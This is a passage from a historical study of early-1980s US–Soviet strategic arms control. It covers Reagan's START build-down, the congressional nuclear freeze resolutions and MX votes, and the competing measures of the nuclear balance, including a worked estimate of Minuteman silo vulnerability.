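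They counted 8,800 missile warheads on each side, so the annual cut came to about 440, and both would reach 5,000 in a little over eight years. The same paper put the number of warheads in place at 7,300 for the United States and 7,900 for the Soviet Union. The 8,800 figure was higher because it followed the SALT rule, which credits every missile with the most warheads anyone has tested on it and is easier for monitors to check. Reaching 5,000 would actually have removed 2,300 American warheads and 2,900 Soviet ones. Officials expected critics to accuse them of retiring 1,500 American warheads that did not exist.

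They also wanted to avoid arguing over what counted as new. The Soviets had built most of their land-based force by modifying existing types, and a modified missile might escape the rule altogether. They saw linking cuts to modernization as a fallback, to be avoided "if possible". Congress evidently got more than a fallback. In his instructions of 4 October, the White House's *U.S. Approach to START Negotiations* (1983), Reagan kept the 5 per cent cut and told the negotiators to begin discussing ratios as well. Each side would retire two existing warheads for each new one on a multiple-warhead ICBM, and three for every two new ones on a submarine missile. The instructions gave no ratio for single-warhead missiles. The ratios would become a formal American proposal only after officials had worked out definitions and verification rules.

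In any year, whichever rule produced the larger cut would apply. With *m* new warheads on multiple-warhead ICBMs and *s* on submarine missiles, this amounts to:

net cut for the year = the larger of 440 and (m + s/2)

The ratios would seldom have affected the United States. If it had deployed the 100 MX missiles over three years and added one Trident submarine with 192 warheads each year, the ratios would have required a net cut of about 429 warheads a year (333 for the MX and 96 for Trident), just under the 440 that the annual percentage rule already demanded. The ratios would have required a larger cut than that rule only on a faster schedule. Deploying the MX in two years, for instance, would have raised the figure to 596. The percentage rule would therefore have determined nearly all the reductions, and it would have applied equally to a Soviet Union that deployed nothing new. In effect,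 the build-down had become a timetable for reaching Reagan's original limit of 5,000 warheads.

Reagan announced the build-down in the Rose Garden the same afternoon, without giving the ratios. He complained that Moscow had been "stonewalling" and named James Woolsey, a member of the Scowcroft commission, to the delegation (Reagan Library, 1983). Moscow put its own comprehensive freeze before the United Nations that day.

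### What the freeze movement and Moscow could object to

Forsberg wanted to stop the next generation of counterforce weapons, but the build-down would have let both sides test and deploy them. Counterforce capability could have grown even as the number of warheads fell. By the IISS formula for counter-military potential, 1,000 new warheads score twice as high in total as 2,000 old ones of equal yield if they are twice as accurate. Reducing CEP by about 30 per cent would have been enough to offset the retirement of two old warheads for each new one.

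The movement's old complaint about exceptions for "stabilizing" weapons applied here too. The American formula required fewer old warheads to be retired for each new submarine warhead than for each new warhead on a multiple-warhead ICBM, because submarines are hard to find and their missiles had been too inaccurate to threaten silos. Trident II would have been accurate enough to do so, and the Clark paper paired it with the MX as a way to push the Soviet Union out of large silo-based missiles. A rule that treated all submarine missiles alike would have given easier terms to Trident II, one of the three weapons the movement most feared.

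The build-down did meet Joseph Nye's objection to the freeze. It allowed both countries to replace large missiles with small single-warhead ones, which a freeze would have forbidden. It also let the United States renew its bombers and submarines as Soviet defences improved. People who feared old and vulnerable forces therefore had good reason to prefer it, though those who feared accurate new missiles did not.

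American officials expected Moscow to object that the formula did not count bomber weapons, and privately to want more than 5,000 missile warheads. Soviet negotiators had already made a similar objection, saying that START protected some 8,000 American air-launched cruise missiles, the number that 400 bombers with 20 each would carry. The United States actually planned for 3,000 to 4,000, and Reagan's October instructions authorized Rowny to discuss a lower limit. But the instructions also ruled out treating a bomber's weapons like missile warheads, because bombers had to get through Soviet air defences, which were not under negotiation.

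That is a reasonable military distinction, but it still gave Moscow its own grounds to complain of being locked into a disadvantage. At the end of the build-down each side would have had 5,000 missile warheads, but the United States would also have had several thousand cruise missiles. The Soviet Union would have been allowed to match them but had no comparable force in service, and it would have had to cut the heavy ICBMs that offset the American lead in the air. The two sides' forces might therefore have remained unequal for years under equal treaty ceilings.

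The officials also predicted that Moscow might try to exploit the build-down by accepting the link with modernization and then postponing its own, or by exempting missiles it had already flight-tested. They named the SS-X-24, a new multiple-warhead ICBM, and two other Soviet missiles in late development. Those missiles weaken Lehman's picture of a Soviet Union that could simply put off modernizing, because a government about to deploy three new missiles would soon have had to retire older warheads in exchange. They do support the officials' worry that the build-down's effect would depend on which weapons counted as new.

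They did not expect Moscow to make a major move in START until the dispute over missiles in Europe became clearer. The INF talks broke down within two months of Reagan's announcement.

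## The freeze resolutions in Congress, 1982–1983

In May 1983, five months before Reagan announced the build-down, the House voted 278 to 149 for a nuclear freeze. The resolution was based on the one Kennedy and Hatfield had introduced in March 1982, but members had spent nearly fourteen months rewriting it. Many of their additions addressed some part of the lock-in charge. The additions also made the freeze so conditional that a member could vote for it in May, vote to fund the MX in July, and claim with some justification to have been consistent.

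### From the first text to a two-vote defeat

On 10 March 1982, the day Kennedy and Hatfield introduced their resolution in the Senate, two Massachusetts congressmen, the Democrat Edward Markey and the Republican Silvio Conte, introduced the same text in the House. The text, which the National Academies print in full, made a freeze an "immediate" objective, though people soon called it a resolution for an immediate freeze. The two governments were only to "decide when and how to achieve" a freeze. That made the resolution easier to sign than Forsberg's demand that they stop, since a member who doubted that a complete freeze was practical could leave the terms to the diplomats.

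The resolution also singled out destabilizing weapons whose deployment would make a freeze harder to reach. That description fits weapons not yet in service, such as the MX, better than it fits the Soviet SS-18s, which were already deployed.

In the Senate, where Republicans had the majority, the Foreign Relations Committee approved its own resolution on 9 June by 12 votes to 5. The committee commended Reagan's START proposal, called for sharp cuts to equal levels of missiles and warheads, and asked the United States not to undercut the SALT agreements. It left out the word "freeze". According to Lowenthal and Freedman, a Judiciary subcommittee reported in September that the resolution was an unconstitutional exercise of congressional power.

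On 23 June the Foreign Affairs Committee of the Democratic-controlled House approved a freeze resolution, House Joint Resolution 521. Accounts of the vote differ. Lowenthal and Freedman give 28–8. The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze* gives 26–9, with seven Republicans in favour, and the newspaper's *Besides A-freeze, House panel also backs SALT II* (1982), printed a day later, gives 26–4. The 28–8 count is the most reliable, because Lowenthal and Freedman were writing for Congress months afterwards and list the committee's own report and printed proceedings among their references.

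The committee made the freeze a goal of START, which was to open six days later. This left the freeze to negotiators working for a president who opposed it. The committee also urged prompt approval of SALT II, provided the United States could still verify compliance. This addressed the complaint that a freeze would distract from the treaty.

Reagan's spokesman said the president did not think the committee spoke for most of the House, and on 5 August the House narrowly proved him right. It voted 204 to 202 to adopt a substitute from William Broomfield, a Michigan Republican, that put reductions before the freeze, as Jackson and Warner had proposed in the Senate. If one member had changed sides, the tie would have defeated the substitute and saved the committee's text.

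Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*, a page in a database of congressional votes, summarizes the substitute resolution. The House urged the Soviet Union to conclude an agreement freezing strategic forces at "equal and substantially reduced levels". It also reaffirmed an existing law against any arms agreement that left American forces inferior to Soviet ones. Because the substitute dealt only with strategic forces, its freeze would not have covered the American missiles due to be deployed in Europe, even after the cuts.

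Supporters of the original text then tried to send the resolution back to committee but lost, 175–229. The House passed the amended resolution by 273 to 125. At least 69 members who had not voted for Broomfield's substitute therefore voted for the resolution that contained it. Some presumably preferred a distant freeze to none, and few politicians probably wanted to face an election after voting against arms control altogether.

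Reagan said the result provided "strong support for our negotiators" (Reagan Library (1982)). The Soviet news agency TASS accused his administration of winning by "undisguised scare tactics and blackmail". The White House had pressed members hard, but the vote was much closer than political analysts had expected. The narrow defeat strengthened the freeze movement's claim to be a serious challenge to the president's policy.

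### The long debate of 1983

After the November elections, freeze supporters claimed that their campaign had added 20 to 30 friendly seats in the House. It is impossible to tell how many of those seats the freeze won, because the president's party usually loses seats in midterms and the country was in a recession. The sponsors did start the new Congress in a stronger position. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *ERA introduced again as Congress convenes*, 152 House members of both parties signed a freeze resolution at the start of the session.

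The Senate sponsors kept the 1982 wording almost intact. The Unitarian Universalist Association, a liberal religious denomination, endorsed the Senate text in its *Nuclear Freeze 1983 General Resolution* (1983), which quotes the opening as "an immediate arms control objective". The 1982 version had read "strategic arms control objective". If the quotation is exact, dropping "strategic" made it clearer that the freeze would cover missiles in Europe.

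Clement Zablocki, the Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, sponsored House Joint Resolution 13. According to the dates in its *Calling for a mutual and verifiable freeze* (1983), the committee heard thirteen witnesses over two days and completed its work on 8 March. Reagan called the freeze "a very dangerous fraud" the same day. Time's *Old resolutions never die, they just get amended* reported that the committee approved the resolution by 27 votes to 9, with four Republicans and all but one Democrat in favour. The freeze had lost some Republican support since the previous summer. The resolution's title no longer mentioned SALT II.

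*Time* expected the House to pass the resolution within the week, but it took nearly two months. In mid-March, opponents tried to change the resolution to let Reagan choose between negotiating the freeze and negotiating his own reductions, a choice he already had. They lost 215 to 209, and would have won if four members had switched their votes.

Samuel Stratton, a conservative Democrat, then proposed to exempt the MX, the B-1 and other parts of Reagan's programme from the freeze. Without the exemption, he argued, a freeze would cripple the American deterrent within a few years. In effect he was asking for a freeze that bound only the Soviet Union, unless Moscow received exemptions of its own. The House rejected his amendment by 226 to 195. Markey told its supporters that if they wanted to build the MX, the Trident missile and "all the other first-strike weapons, that's fine", but his side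 did not. The vote count and the quotation come from NZPA-Reuter's *Decks cleared for N-arms freeze plea*.

The sponsors had more trouble explaining what the resolution would do. A joint resolution goes to the president for signature and can become law, but this one only stated what the aims of negotiations should be. MacKay, in *The nuclear freeze resolution*, describes much of the debate as stuck on whether Reagan was free to ignore it. Henry Hyde, an Illinois Republican who led the opposition on the floor, pictured Zablocki standing on two stools, marked "binding" and "not binding", as they slid apart. Robert Michel, the Republican leader, said that after thirteen hours the sponsors were "totally confused as to what their own resolution meant", and compared it to 50 pounds of jello.

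Michel had an interest in making it look that way, but the confusion was partly real. A resolution ordering the president to negotiate a freeze would have intruded on his power to make treaties, while a nonbinding one could hardly stop him from continuing what he was already doing. The House eventually added a statement that nothing in the resolution superseded the treaty power.

Opponents kept offering amendments through April, partly to win changes and partly to obscure a simple idea with detail. Late in the month, Zablocki won a vote that ended debate on most of the remaining amendments. By the end, the House had spent 42 hours over six days on the resolution. Paul Simon, an Illinois Democrat, complained that it was "basically a message to the president" and that everyone knew how the vote would come out.

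### What the House added

The House passed the resolution on 4 May 1983. The table compares it with the Kennedy–Hatfield text, using extracts from the National Academies and the summary in Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*.

| | Kennedy–Hatfield, March 1982 | H.J.Res. 13 as passed, May 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| The balance | No statement | "essential equivalence in overall nuclear capabilities at present and in the future" |
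| The freeze | The two countries "decide when and how to achieve" it | START pursues "an immediate, mutual and verifiable freeze"; negotiators still decide "when and how" |
| What it covers | Testing, production and further deployment of warheads, missiles and other delivery systems | The same, plus air defences against nuclear bombers and systems that threaten missile submarines |
| Destabilizing weapons | Those that would make a freeze harder to achieve | Those that give either side "even the hypothetical advantages of a first strike" |
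| Reductions | To follow the freeze, by annual percentages or equally effective means | To follow the freeze "within a reasonable specified period of time" |
| New American weapons before a freeze | No statement | Permitted until both countries ratify an agreement |
| Missiles in Europe | No separate provision | INF talks to join START; NATO's 1979 decision stands until there is an agreement |
| Verification | The freeze must be verifiable | "Cooperative measures", with on-site inspection where appropriate |

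The House text was firmer than the original in asking for an immediate freeze, but two lines later it left the timing to negotiators. The new definition of destabilizing weapons also shifted the emphasis, since it still covered the MX but applied equally to the SS-18, which the administration regarded as the best first-strike weapon in either arsenal.

Reagan's main objection to a freeze was that the Soviet Union was ahead. The House responded with a resolution calling for the "maintenance" of "essential equivalence", but it did not settle whether American and Soviet forces were already equal. Freeze supporters could read "maintenance" as confirmation that they were, since only an existing balance can be maintained. Reagan agreed that a balance was essential but said that an immediate freeze would prevent the United States from having one (Reagan Library (1983)).

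Members also provided for a vigorous programme of research, development and safety improvements. According to the National Academies, this was meant to ensure that a freeze would not hold American forces at levels inferior to the Soviet Union's. Voteview's summary instead describes the programme as assuring American "superiority". The National Academies' wording is more likely to be right, since a demand for superiority would contradict the resolution's first line. Research would have given the United States some protection against breakout, because its laboratories could have kept designing weapons. It would not have closed an existing gap, because the freeze banned the tests needed to turn a design into a usable weapon.

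The resolution only partly addressed the complaint that American weapons were older. Like Forsberg's plan, it let either side replace weapons one for one with others of the same type, and it allowed safety improvements to bombers. The United States could therefore replace an old B-52 with a new B-52, but not with a B-1. Under a much looser provision, a freeze was not to stop the United States from taking measures with its strategic systems to protect American lives. Almost any weapon can be defended on that ground, so a president who read the provision broadly could have used it to nullify the freeze.

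Extending the freeze to air defences and anti-submarine forces answered the objection that it would leave Soviet defences unfrozen. In Europe, where the Soviet lead was hardest to deny, the House resolution allowed NATO to deploy the first American missiles on schedule in late 1983 unless the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a freeze before then.

Permission to keep modernizing until ratification mattered more than any of these. In March the House had refused to exempt the MX and the B-1 from a freeze, but its final text allowed the United States to build both until a freeze took effect. Given the pace of earlier negotiations, that might have been after the first MX missiles were due in 1986. The administration could hardly complain that such a freeze would lock the United States into its 1983 position. But the Soviet Union would also have kept building in the meantime, which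 critics had identified as a weakness of Jackson and Warner's plan, and much of what the freeze movement wanted to stop would have gone ahead.

### The Levitas amendment

Just before the final vote, the House voted 221 to 203 to adopt an amendment by Elliott Levitas, a Georgia Democrat. It required the two sides to complete the reductions "within a reasonable specified period of time", which the negotiators would set. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*, supporters of the freeze and Reagan's backers agreed that the freeze would lapse if the two sides missed the deadline, although the quoted words do not say so.

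The deadline for cuts addressed the central claim of the lock-in charge, that a freeze would make a Soviet lead permanent. If the Soviet Union was ahead in 1983 and content to stay there, it could have kept its lead under a simple freeze by refusing every proposal for cuts. With a deadline, the United States could have built the MX and Trident II if Moscow refused cuts, so Moscow would have had a reason to bargain.

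The protection had limits, though. Soviet negotiators would have helped set the deadline and could have held out for a long one. American factories and design teams would have stood idle until then, and an administration that wanted to restart them would have had to persuade Congress to fund them again. The clause would also have let any government that disliked the freeze get out of it. An American president who wanted new missiles could have asked for cuts he knew Moscow would reject, waited for the deadline, and resumed building.

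Once they had won this change, opponents allowed a final vote. At least 64 members voted for both the Levitas amendment and the resolution. Perhaps some of them would have voted against the resolution if the freeze could not expire.

Both sides claimed victory. Freeze supporters pointed out that the resolution still put the freeze before the reductions, the order they had failed to win in August 1982. "Make no mistake about it, the pure 'freeze' has lost," Michel told the House, and Reagan called the Levitas amendment "especially welcome". In the same statement, Reagan said the rest of the resolution was so internally inconsistent that "interpretation is difficult", and that he could not responsibly support it.

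Each claim is partly true. The movement had persuaded the House to endorse, by a margin of 129 votes, a policy the president had spent a year attacking. Its opponents had ensured that the endorsement put very little pressure on any particular weapon. Reagan would almost certainly have vetoed the resolution if the Senate had passed it, and in March only 34 of 100 senators had supported a freeze.

### The same members and the MX

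On 24 May, twenty days after the freeze vote, the House passed a resolution supporting the Scowcroft commission's recommendations, which included putting 100 MX missiles in existing silos. Reagan thanked members of both parties for a "wise, courageous step forward" (Reagan Library (1983)).

In July the House voted 220 to 207 against an amendment to strike the authorization for buying the MX missile (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 248*). On 1 November it again refused to strike funds for the missile, this time $2.2 billion, by 217 votes to 208 (Voteview, *Key Vote 98th Congress > House > Vote 409*).

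In May, 278 members had voted for the freeze. At least 71 of them did not vote to stop the MX missile in July, even if every vote against it came from a freeze supporter. Seven more votes from this group would have been enough to stop it. In November, at least 70 freeze supporters did not vote to stop the missile, and five more votes from them would have been enough.

These members may have been sincere. The resolution allowed the United States to modernize until a mutual freeze took effect, and a member could want both countries to stop without wanting his own to stop first. Some also thought that funding the MX would give Moscow a reason to negotiate. Others had agreed with the administration to support the missile in exchange for the changes in START that led to the build-down. Still, at least a quarter of the House majority for the freeze also supported the MX, one of the weapons the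 movement most wanted to stop.

### The Senate, and the turn to money

In September 1983 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee did not have a majority for either the freeze or the build-down. It sent both to the full Senate and said it agreed with neither.

Kennedy did not expect to win in the Senate, but freeze supporters wanted every senator on record before the election year began. On 31 October he offered the freeze as an amendment to a bill raising the national debt limit. Voteview's *Key Vote 98th Congress > Senate > Vote 317* lists Robert Dole, a Kansas Republican, as sponsor of the motion to table the amendment, a step that would dispose of it without a direct vote on its merits. The Senate tabled the amendment by 58 votes to 40. The freeze had gained a few votes since March but was still well short of a majority.

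Supporters of the build-down then offered their own amendment, which gave senators who had just voted against the freeze an arms control measure to support. Reagan had by then added a more detailed build-down to the American START position, so a vote on the senators' simpler version had become awkward for everyone. The Senate voted 84 to 13 against tabling the amendment, on the understanding that its sponsors would then withdraw it, which they did. The vote therefore does not show how many senators supported the build-down itself.

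At its fourth national conference that December, the freeze campaign shifted its focus from resolutions to funding. Two years of resolutions had expressed the opinion of Congress but had not stopped any weapons. Delegates decided to ask Congress to suspend funds for testing nuclear warheads, and for testing and deploying new ballistic missiles and anti-satellite weapons, for as long as the Soviet Union halted the same activities. Talks on a comprehensive freeze would begin at once and cover whatever the moratorium left out.

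The proposal kept Forsberg's condition that both sides stop, but it was narrower than her freeze because it left production, bombers and air-launched cruise missiles to the later talks. Bomber programmes designed to get past Soviet air defences could continue, so opponents could less easily argue that the proposal would leave the United States unable to overcome those defences.

Support in Congress nevertheless shrank. Members could no longer back the freeze and vote for the MX, as some had in 1983, because the new proposal would have stopped the missile's test flights. The MX votes suggest that the campaign could count on about 208 members, compared with the 278 who had voted for the resolution. By the spring of 1984 the freeze had become one of several arms control proposals before Congress.

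In the summer of 1984 the Democratic platform adopted a version of the freeze. On 20 January 1985, his first day in office, a Democratic president would begin moratoria on underground nuclear tests, new strategic ballistic missiles, space weapons and nuclear-armed sea-launched cruise missiles. The moratoria would last for a fixed period of negotiations, as long as the Soviet Union did the same, and lead to a comprehensive freeze. Walter Mondale, the party's candidate, promised to carry this out, but in November he lost every state except Minnesota.

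## Was the Soviet Union ahead?

The lock-in charge depends on whether American and Soviet forces were already equal, a question the House declined to answer in 1983. Reagan claimed a Soviet lead "on balance", which assumes that each side's advantages can be added up. There was no agreed way to do this, and which side led depended on the measure.

### Who led on each measure

The margins below are ratios of 1982 figures from Wrenn and the IISS. The number of Soviet bombers comes from the American briefing chart.

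| Measure | Leader | Margin | What the measure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, land and sea | Soviet Union | 1.5 to 1 | Warheads per missile |
| Missile throw-weight | Soviet Union | 2.75 to 1 | Accuracy |
| Warheads on land-based missiles | Soviet Union | 2.6 to 1 | Accuracy, submarines, bombers |
| Equivalent megatonnage | Soviet Union | 1.6 to 1 | Accuracy |
| Warheads on submarine missiles | United States | 2.8 to 1 | Weakness against silos |
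| All warheads, including bombers' | United States | 1.3 to 1 | Yield |
| Bombers | United States | 2.4 to 1, or 1.5 to 1 if Backfires count | Soviet air defences |

The Soviet leads in throw-weight, megatonnage and land-based warheads overlap, because a big missile has a high throw-weight, room for many warheads and usually a large yield. Anyone who cites the three leads as separate proofs of superiority is partly counting the SS-18 three times. The American leads overlap too, since submarine warheads account for most of the lead in total warheads.

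Some of the Soviet margins also meant less than they appear to. Podvig (2008), in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't*, found in Soviet records that about 100 of the 1,398 Soviet ICBMs stood in their silos without warheads in 1982. Senator Carl Levin questioned megatonnage as a measure on 11 May 1982, at the hearing printed as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Nomination of John W. Vessey, Jr., to Be Chairman* (1982). He said that close to a third of American ICBM megatonnage sat on old Titan missiles, which the administration wanted to retire early. It would hardly have wanted to do so if it thought megatonnage decided who was ahead. General Vessey, Reagan's nominee to chair the Joint Chiefs of Staff, replied that reliability and accuracy were better measures.

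Lowenthal and Freedman gave the United States the lead in accuracy. It also led in survivability, because it kept a larger share of its warheads on submarines. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025), a study of the START talks, cites an American estimate that in 1980 the Soviet Union had 75 per cent of its strategic warheads on ICBMs and 20 per cent on submarines, compared with 24 and 50 per cent for the United States. A successful attack on silos would have destroyed about three times as large a share of the Soviet force as of the American one. The study concludes that by the early 1980s the balance was tilting towards the United States, and would tilt further as American missiles became more accurate. Richard Burt had defended Reagan's remark by pointing to trends, but on this account the most important trend favoured the United States.

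Levin also asked Vessey whether he would exchange American military capability for the Soviet Union's. General David Jones, then the chairman, had said no when Levin asked him the same question the year before. Vessey raised the idea of trading with Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff, and said "Not on your life". When Levin asked him to consider military capability alone, he again said he would not trade.

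Freeze supporters liked this kind of answer, but it is limited evidence about the nuclear balance, because Levin had asked about military capability as a whole and Vessey's reasons included allies, the economy and agriculture. On nuclear weapons Vessey was more equivocal. He said the Soviets could probably do more damage to the United States than they would suffer, and "in that sense there is an element of superiority". Asked whether the United States was inferior on all measures together, he called the question difficult and said the country could carry out its war plans, though at a growing risk. He also opposed a freeze and supported the MX and the B-1. Vessey, the president's chief military adviser, thus argued for modernization without endorsing the president's claim about the balance.

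Others denied outright that the Soviet Union was ahead. Two days after Vessey's hearing, the physicist Hans Bethe told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States was "not inferior to the Russians in strategic armaments". According to The Texas Observer, even Henry Jackson, who opposed an immediate freeze, rejected Reagan's remarks.

### An attack on the silos, step by step

The administration's best reply was that totals do not matter if one side can destroy the other's most useful weapons. Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defence, made an early version of this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in 1976, comparing the throw-weight each side would have left after a nuclear exchange. American intelligence estimates adopted measures of this kind in 1976–77 and, Podvig notes, dropped them in 1981. Reagan's remark in March 1982 that the Soviets could absorb a retaliatory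 blow "and hit us again" was close to the discarded measure. Lowenthal and Freedman report that even people who took the window of vulnerability seriously criticised the remark.

The "window of vulnerability" argument was about how many American silos would survive a Soviet attack. The Soviet Union would aim two warheads at each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos, from different missiles so that one failed launch would not spare a silo. That would take 2,000 warheads, and the Soviet Union had more than 3,000 on its improved SS-18s and SS-19s alone.

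The next question is how close a warhead must land. Podvig assumes that a blast pressure of 1,500 pounds per square inch (psi) destroys a Minuteman silo. By a standard scaling rule, a 500-kiloton warhead, the size on the improved SS-18, produces that pressure out to about 330 metres. Call this distance R. Half of all warheads fall within the CEP, so the chance *k* that a warhead which works lands close enough is:

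k = 1 − 0.5^((R/CEP)²)

Some missiles fail. If a share *r* work, and two warheads attack each silo, the share of silos destroyed is:

d = 1 − (1 − r × k)²

With a CEP of 280 metres, R/CEP is 1.18 and *k* is 0.62. Multiplying *k* by Podvig's reliability of 85 per cent gives each warhead a 53 per cent chance of destroying its silo. Both warheads aimed at a silo fail 22.5 per cent of the time, so about 775 silos are destroyed and 225 survive. The table repeats the calculation for other accuracies, and its last column uses the Minuteman average of 2.1 warheads per missile.

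| CEP | Silos destroyed, of 1,000 | Minuteman warheads left |
|---|---|---|
| 220 m | 892 | about 230 |
| 280 m | 775 | about 470 |
| 350 m | 629 | about 780 |
| 400 m | 537 | about 970 |

American intelligence put the CEP of the improved Soviet missiles at 220 to 280 metres. Podvig quotes its estimate for 1981 that a well-executed strike would destroy 75 to 80 per cent of the silos, rising to about 90 per cent by the mid-1980s. The formula gives nearly the same results at those accuracies, which suggests that the official calculation was sound and that the estimate's correctness depended on the CEP figure.

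Officials sometimes claimed more. Robert Dean of the State Department told a hearing in September 1982 that a Soviet strike could eliminate "somewhere between 90 and 98 percent" of American ICBMs (Federation of American Scientists, *To What Extent Can the Arms Race Be Frozen?*, 1982). With two warheads per silo, each on a separate missile that was 85 per cent reliable, even a perfectly accurate strike would destroy just under 98 per cent, because both missiles would fail about one time in 44.

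The attacker could aim more warheads at each silo, and four per silo at a CEP of 400 metres would destroy about 79 per cent of the silos. But that would take 4,000 warheads, more than the improved SS-18s and SS-19s carried. The first explosions might also wreck the warheads arriving behind them, an effect that arms planners called fratricide and that the formula leaves out. The result also depends on hundreds of missiles, never fired together before, working as well as a few do in tests.

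Even at the accuracy American intelligence feared most, the attack would have used 2,000 Soviet warheads to destroy about 1,870 American ones. An American attack would have destroyed more warheads for each one used, because the average Soviet silo held nearly four. At the September hearing, one questioner told Dean that American missiles threatened less than half the Soviet ICBMs but, because of this concentration, more than half the Soviet warheads. Dean would not comment on the numbers, but he agreed "to a point" with the argument about land-based warheads.

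### What the United States would have had left

About 2,650 warheads on submarines at sea and 600 on bombers that escaped would have survived, along with the remaining Minutemen. The total would have been roughly 3,500 warheads if the CEP was 220 metres and 4,200 if it was 400, so the dispute over accuracy affected about a sixth of the retaliatory force. According to an American estimate of December 1980, the submarines and bombers, with whatever ICBMs survived, could independently destroy more than 70 per cent of Soviet economic value.

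Those who believed in the window of vulnerability accepted most of this. They worried that a president would no longer be able to attack Soviet silos and would have only cities left as targets. The CEP mattered a great deal in attacks on silos, because four times as many Minuteman warheads would survive a Soviet strike with a CEP of 400 metres as one with a CEP of 220 metres.

The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the panel questioning Dean, doubted that a president would want to hit those silos. A government that had just fired first would surely put its remaining missiles on alert to launch at the first warning, so the American warheads would land on empty silos. Besides cities, submarine missiles could destroy airfields, ports and army bases, which are much softer than silos.

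Von Hippel also questioned whether anyone would mistake the attack for a limited one. Dean recalled that James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, had called such a strike credible and cited casualties starting at about 800,000. Von Hippel answered that a review for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee had raised the figure to between 2 million and 20 million, and that later estimates were higher. A president who had lost millions of people would be unlikely to hold back all the submarines just because their missiles could not reach Soviet silos.

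Richard Garwin, a physicist and long-time government consultant on weapons, had a simpler answer: if the Soviets fired first, the United States could launch its own missiles before the Soviet warheads arrived. This would have defeated a strike on silos, but at the risk of the false alarm that Forsberg feared, and Garwin disliked the prospect of Soviet leaders having ten minutes to decide. His better argument was that the Navy could have converted the Trident I missiles on existing submarines into weapons able to attack silos. No official had ever addressed this suggestion, which Garwin took as proof that the government cared about the gap only as a reason to build new weapons.

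Submarines and bombers weaken the window argument only if they can survive too. Dean agreed that the United States was probably ahead in anti-submarine technology. Paul Warnke, who had negotiated SALT II, said that nothing "outside of science fiction" gave legitimate cause for concern about the missile submarines, because the Trident I's range of 4,000 nautical miles gave them so much ocean to hide in. Dean's case was stronger on bombers. He thought Soviet air defences probably more than offset any American advantage in bombers, and pointed out that the United States had no comparable defences. Von Hippel replied that the United States could build them if it wanted to.

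Different missile flight times helped protect American bombers and silos from a combined attack. Soviet submarines close to the American coast could hit bomber bases within minutes, but their missiles were too inaccurate to destroy silos, and ICBMs took about half an hour to arrive. If the Soviet Union launched both at once, explosions at the bomber bases would warn the missile crews well before the silos were hit. If it timed both to land together, the United States would detect the ICBM launches in time for the bombers to take off.

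In April 1983 the Scowcroft commission reported, in Podvig's summary, that a disarming Soviet attack was "virtually impossible". Opponents of the MX could fairly ask why the administration had spent two years calling the existing Minuteman silos indefensible if the new missile could go into them. But the commission had not called the silos safe, and its proposal for a small single-warhead missile makes sense only if their vulnerability was a long-term problem. The National Institute for Public Policy (2024), which reprinted extracts from the report, concludes from it that failing to keep up with an adversary's modernization causes instability. That argument for building new missiles does not depend on the Soviet Union having been ahead in 1983.

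Lowenthal and Freedman worried more about Soviet blackmail than about an actual attack. Such a threat depends on whether an American president believes his missile silos would survive an attack, and most of those who said they would not were his own officials. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the "window of vulnerability" thesis was "exclusively Western", and nobody could cite a Soviet authority in support of it.

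### What Podvig found in the Soviet records

Podvig's evidence comes mainly from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990. The papers include flight-test results and planning figures that American analysts could only guess at in 1982.

American analysts first estimated the CEP of the multiple-warhead missiles that the Soviet Union deployed from 1974 at about 470 metres. Team B, a panel formed in 1976 to offer an alternative reading of the intelligence, challenged that figure, and later estimates assumed about 400. The real figure was 650 to 700 metres. For the improved versions, which began flight tests in 1977, the Americans assumed 220 to 280 metres, while Soviet planners assumed 350 to 400. Because counter-military potential is inversely proportional to the square of the CEP, an estimate of 250 metres for a missile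 that achieves 400 overstates its power against silos by a factor of about 2.6.

With the Soviet planners' figures, the formula leaves between 370 and 460 Minuteman silos intact. Podvig calculates from the actual mix of Soviet missiles that the Soviet force in 1991 had barely reached the capability that American intelligence credited it with in 1981. The missiles were tested over about 6,300 kilometres, but Soviet and American missile fields were 8,000 to 9,000 kilometres apart, so accuracy in a war would probably have been worse. In 1985 American analysts also lowered their estimate of the SS-19's accuracy. They revised its CEP from 0.12 to 0.21 nautical miles, or about 390 metres, which cut its score against silos by two-thirds.

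American intelligence also overestimated how fast the force would grow. In 1981–82 it projected about 10,000 Soviet ICBM warheads by 1988, assuming that Moscow ignored SALT II. Around 1970, Soviet planners had planned to reach 6,200 to 6,500 by the early 1980s and stay at that level. Podvig's figures for 1988 add up to about 6,300. Burt's "momentum" was real in the 1970s, when the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year, but Soviet plans had a ceiling that Washington did not know about.

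American analysts were also wrong about the strength of Soviet silos. Target lists implied that the silos could withstand 5,000 psi, and in some cases up to 25,000. The strongest were built for 1,500, and in 1979 about 41 per cent could withstand 150 or less. American intelligence had expected about 650 Soviet ICBMs to survive an American first strike. Podvig estimates that about 300 were available for retaliation in 1979 and that the number was falling.

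Soviet intentions are harder to infer from test data. A 1977 American estimate held that Soviet leaders meant to "fight, survive, and win a nuclear war". Podvig thinks the records contradict this. In a dispute of the late 1960s that participants called the "small civil war", Soviet officials chose hardened silos over a larger force of vulnerable missiles that would have been useful only for striking first. They designed the new missiles to launch within three minutes of an attack on their silo, and kept working on mobile missiles despite repeated failures. In 1980 they also shelved a guided warhead that would have made their missiles far more accurate, which is hard to explain if they were racing for a first-strike capability.

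None of this is conclusive. A government planning a first strike would also want its remaining missiles to survive, so hardened silos fit both intentions. Podvig says the purpose of the qualitative improvements is somewhat harder to judge, and he does not claim that Soviet programmes were benign. He attributes the programmes mostly to the inertia of the arms industry, which chose three missile types partly to satisfy its design bureaus.

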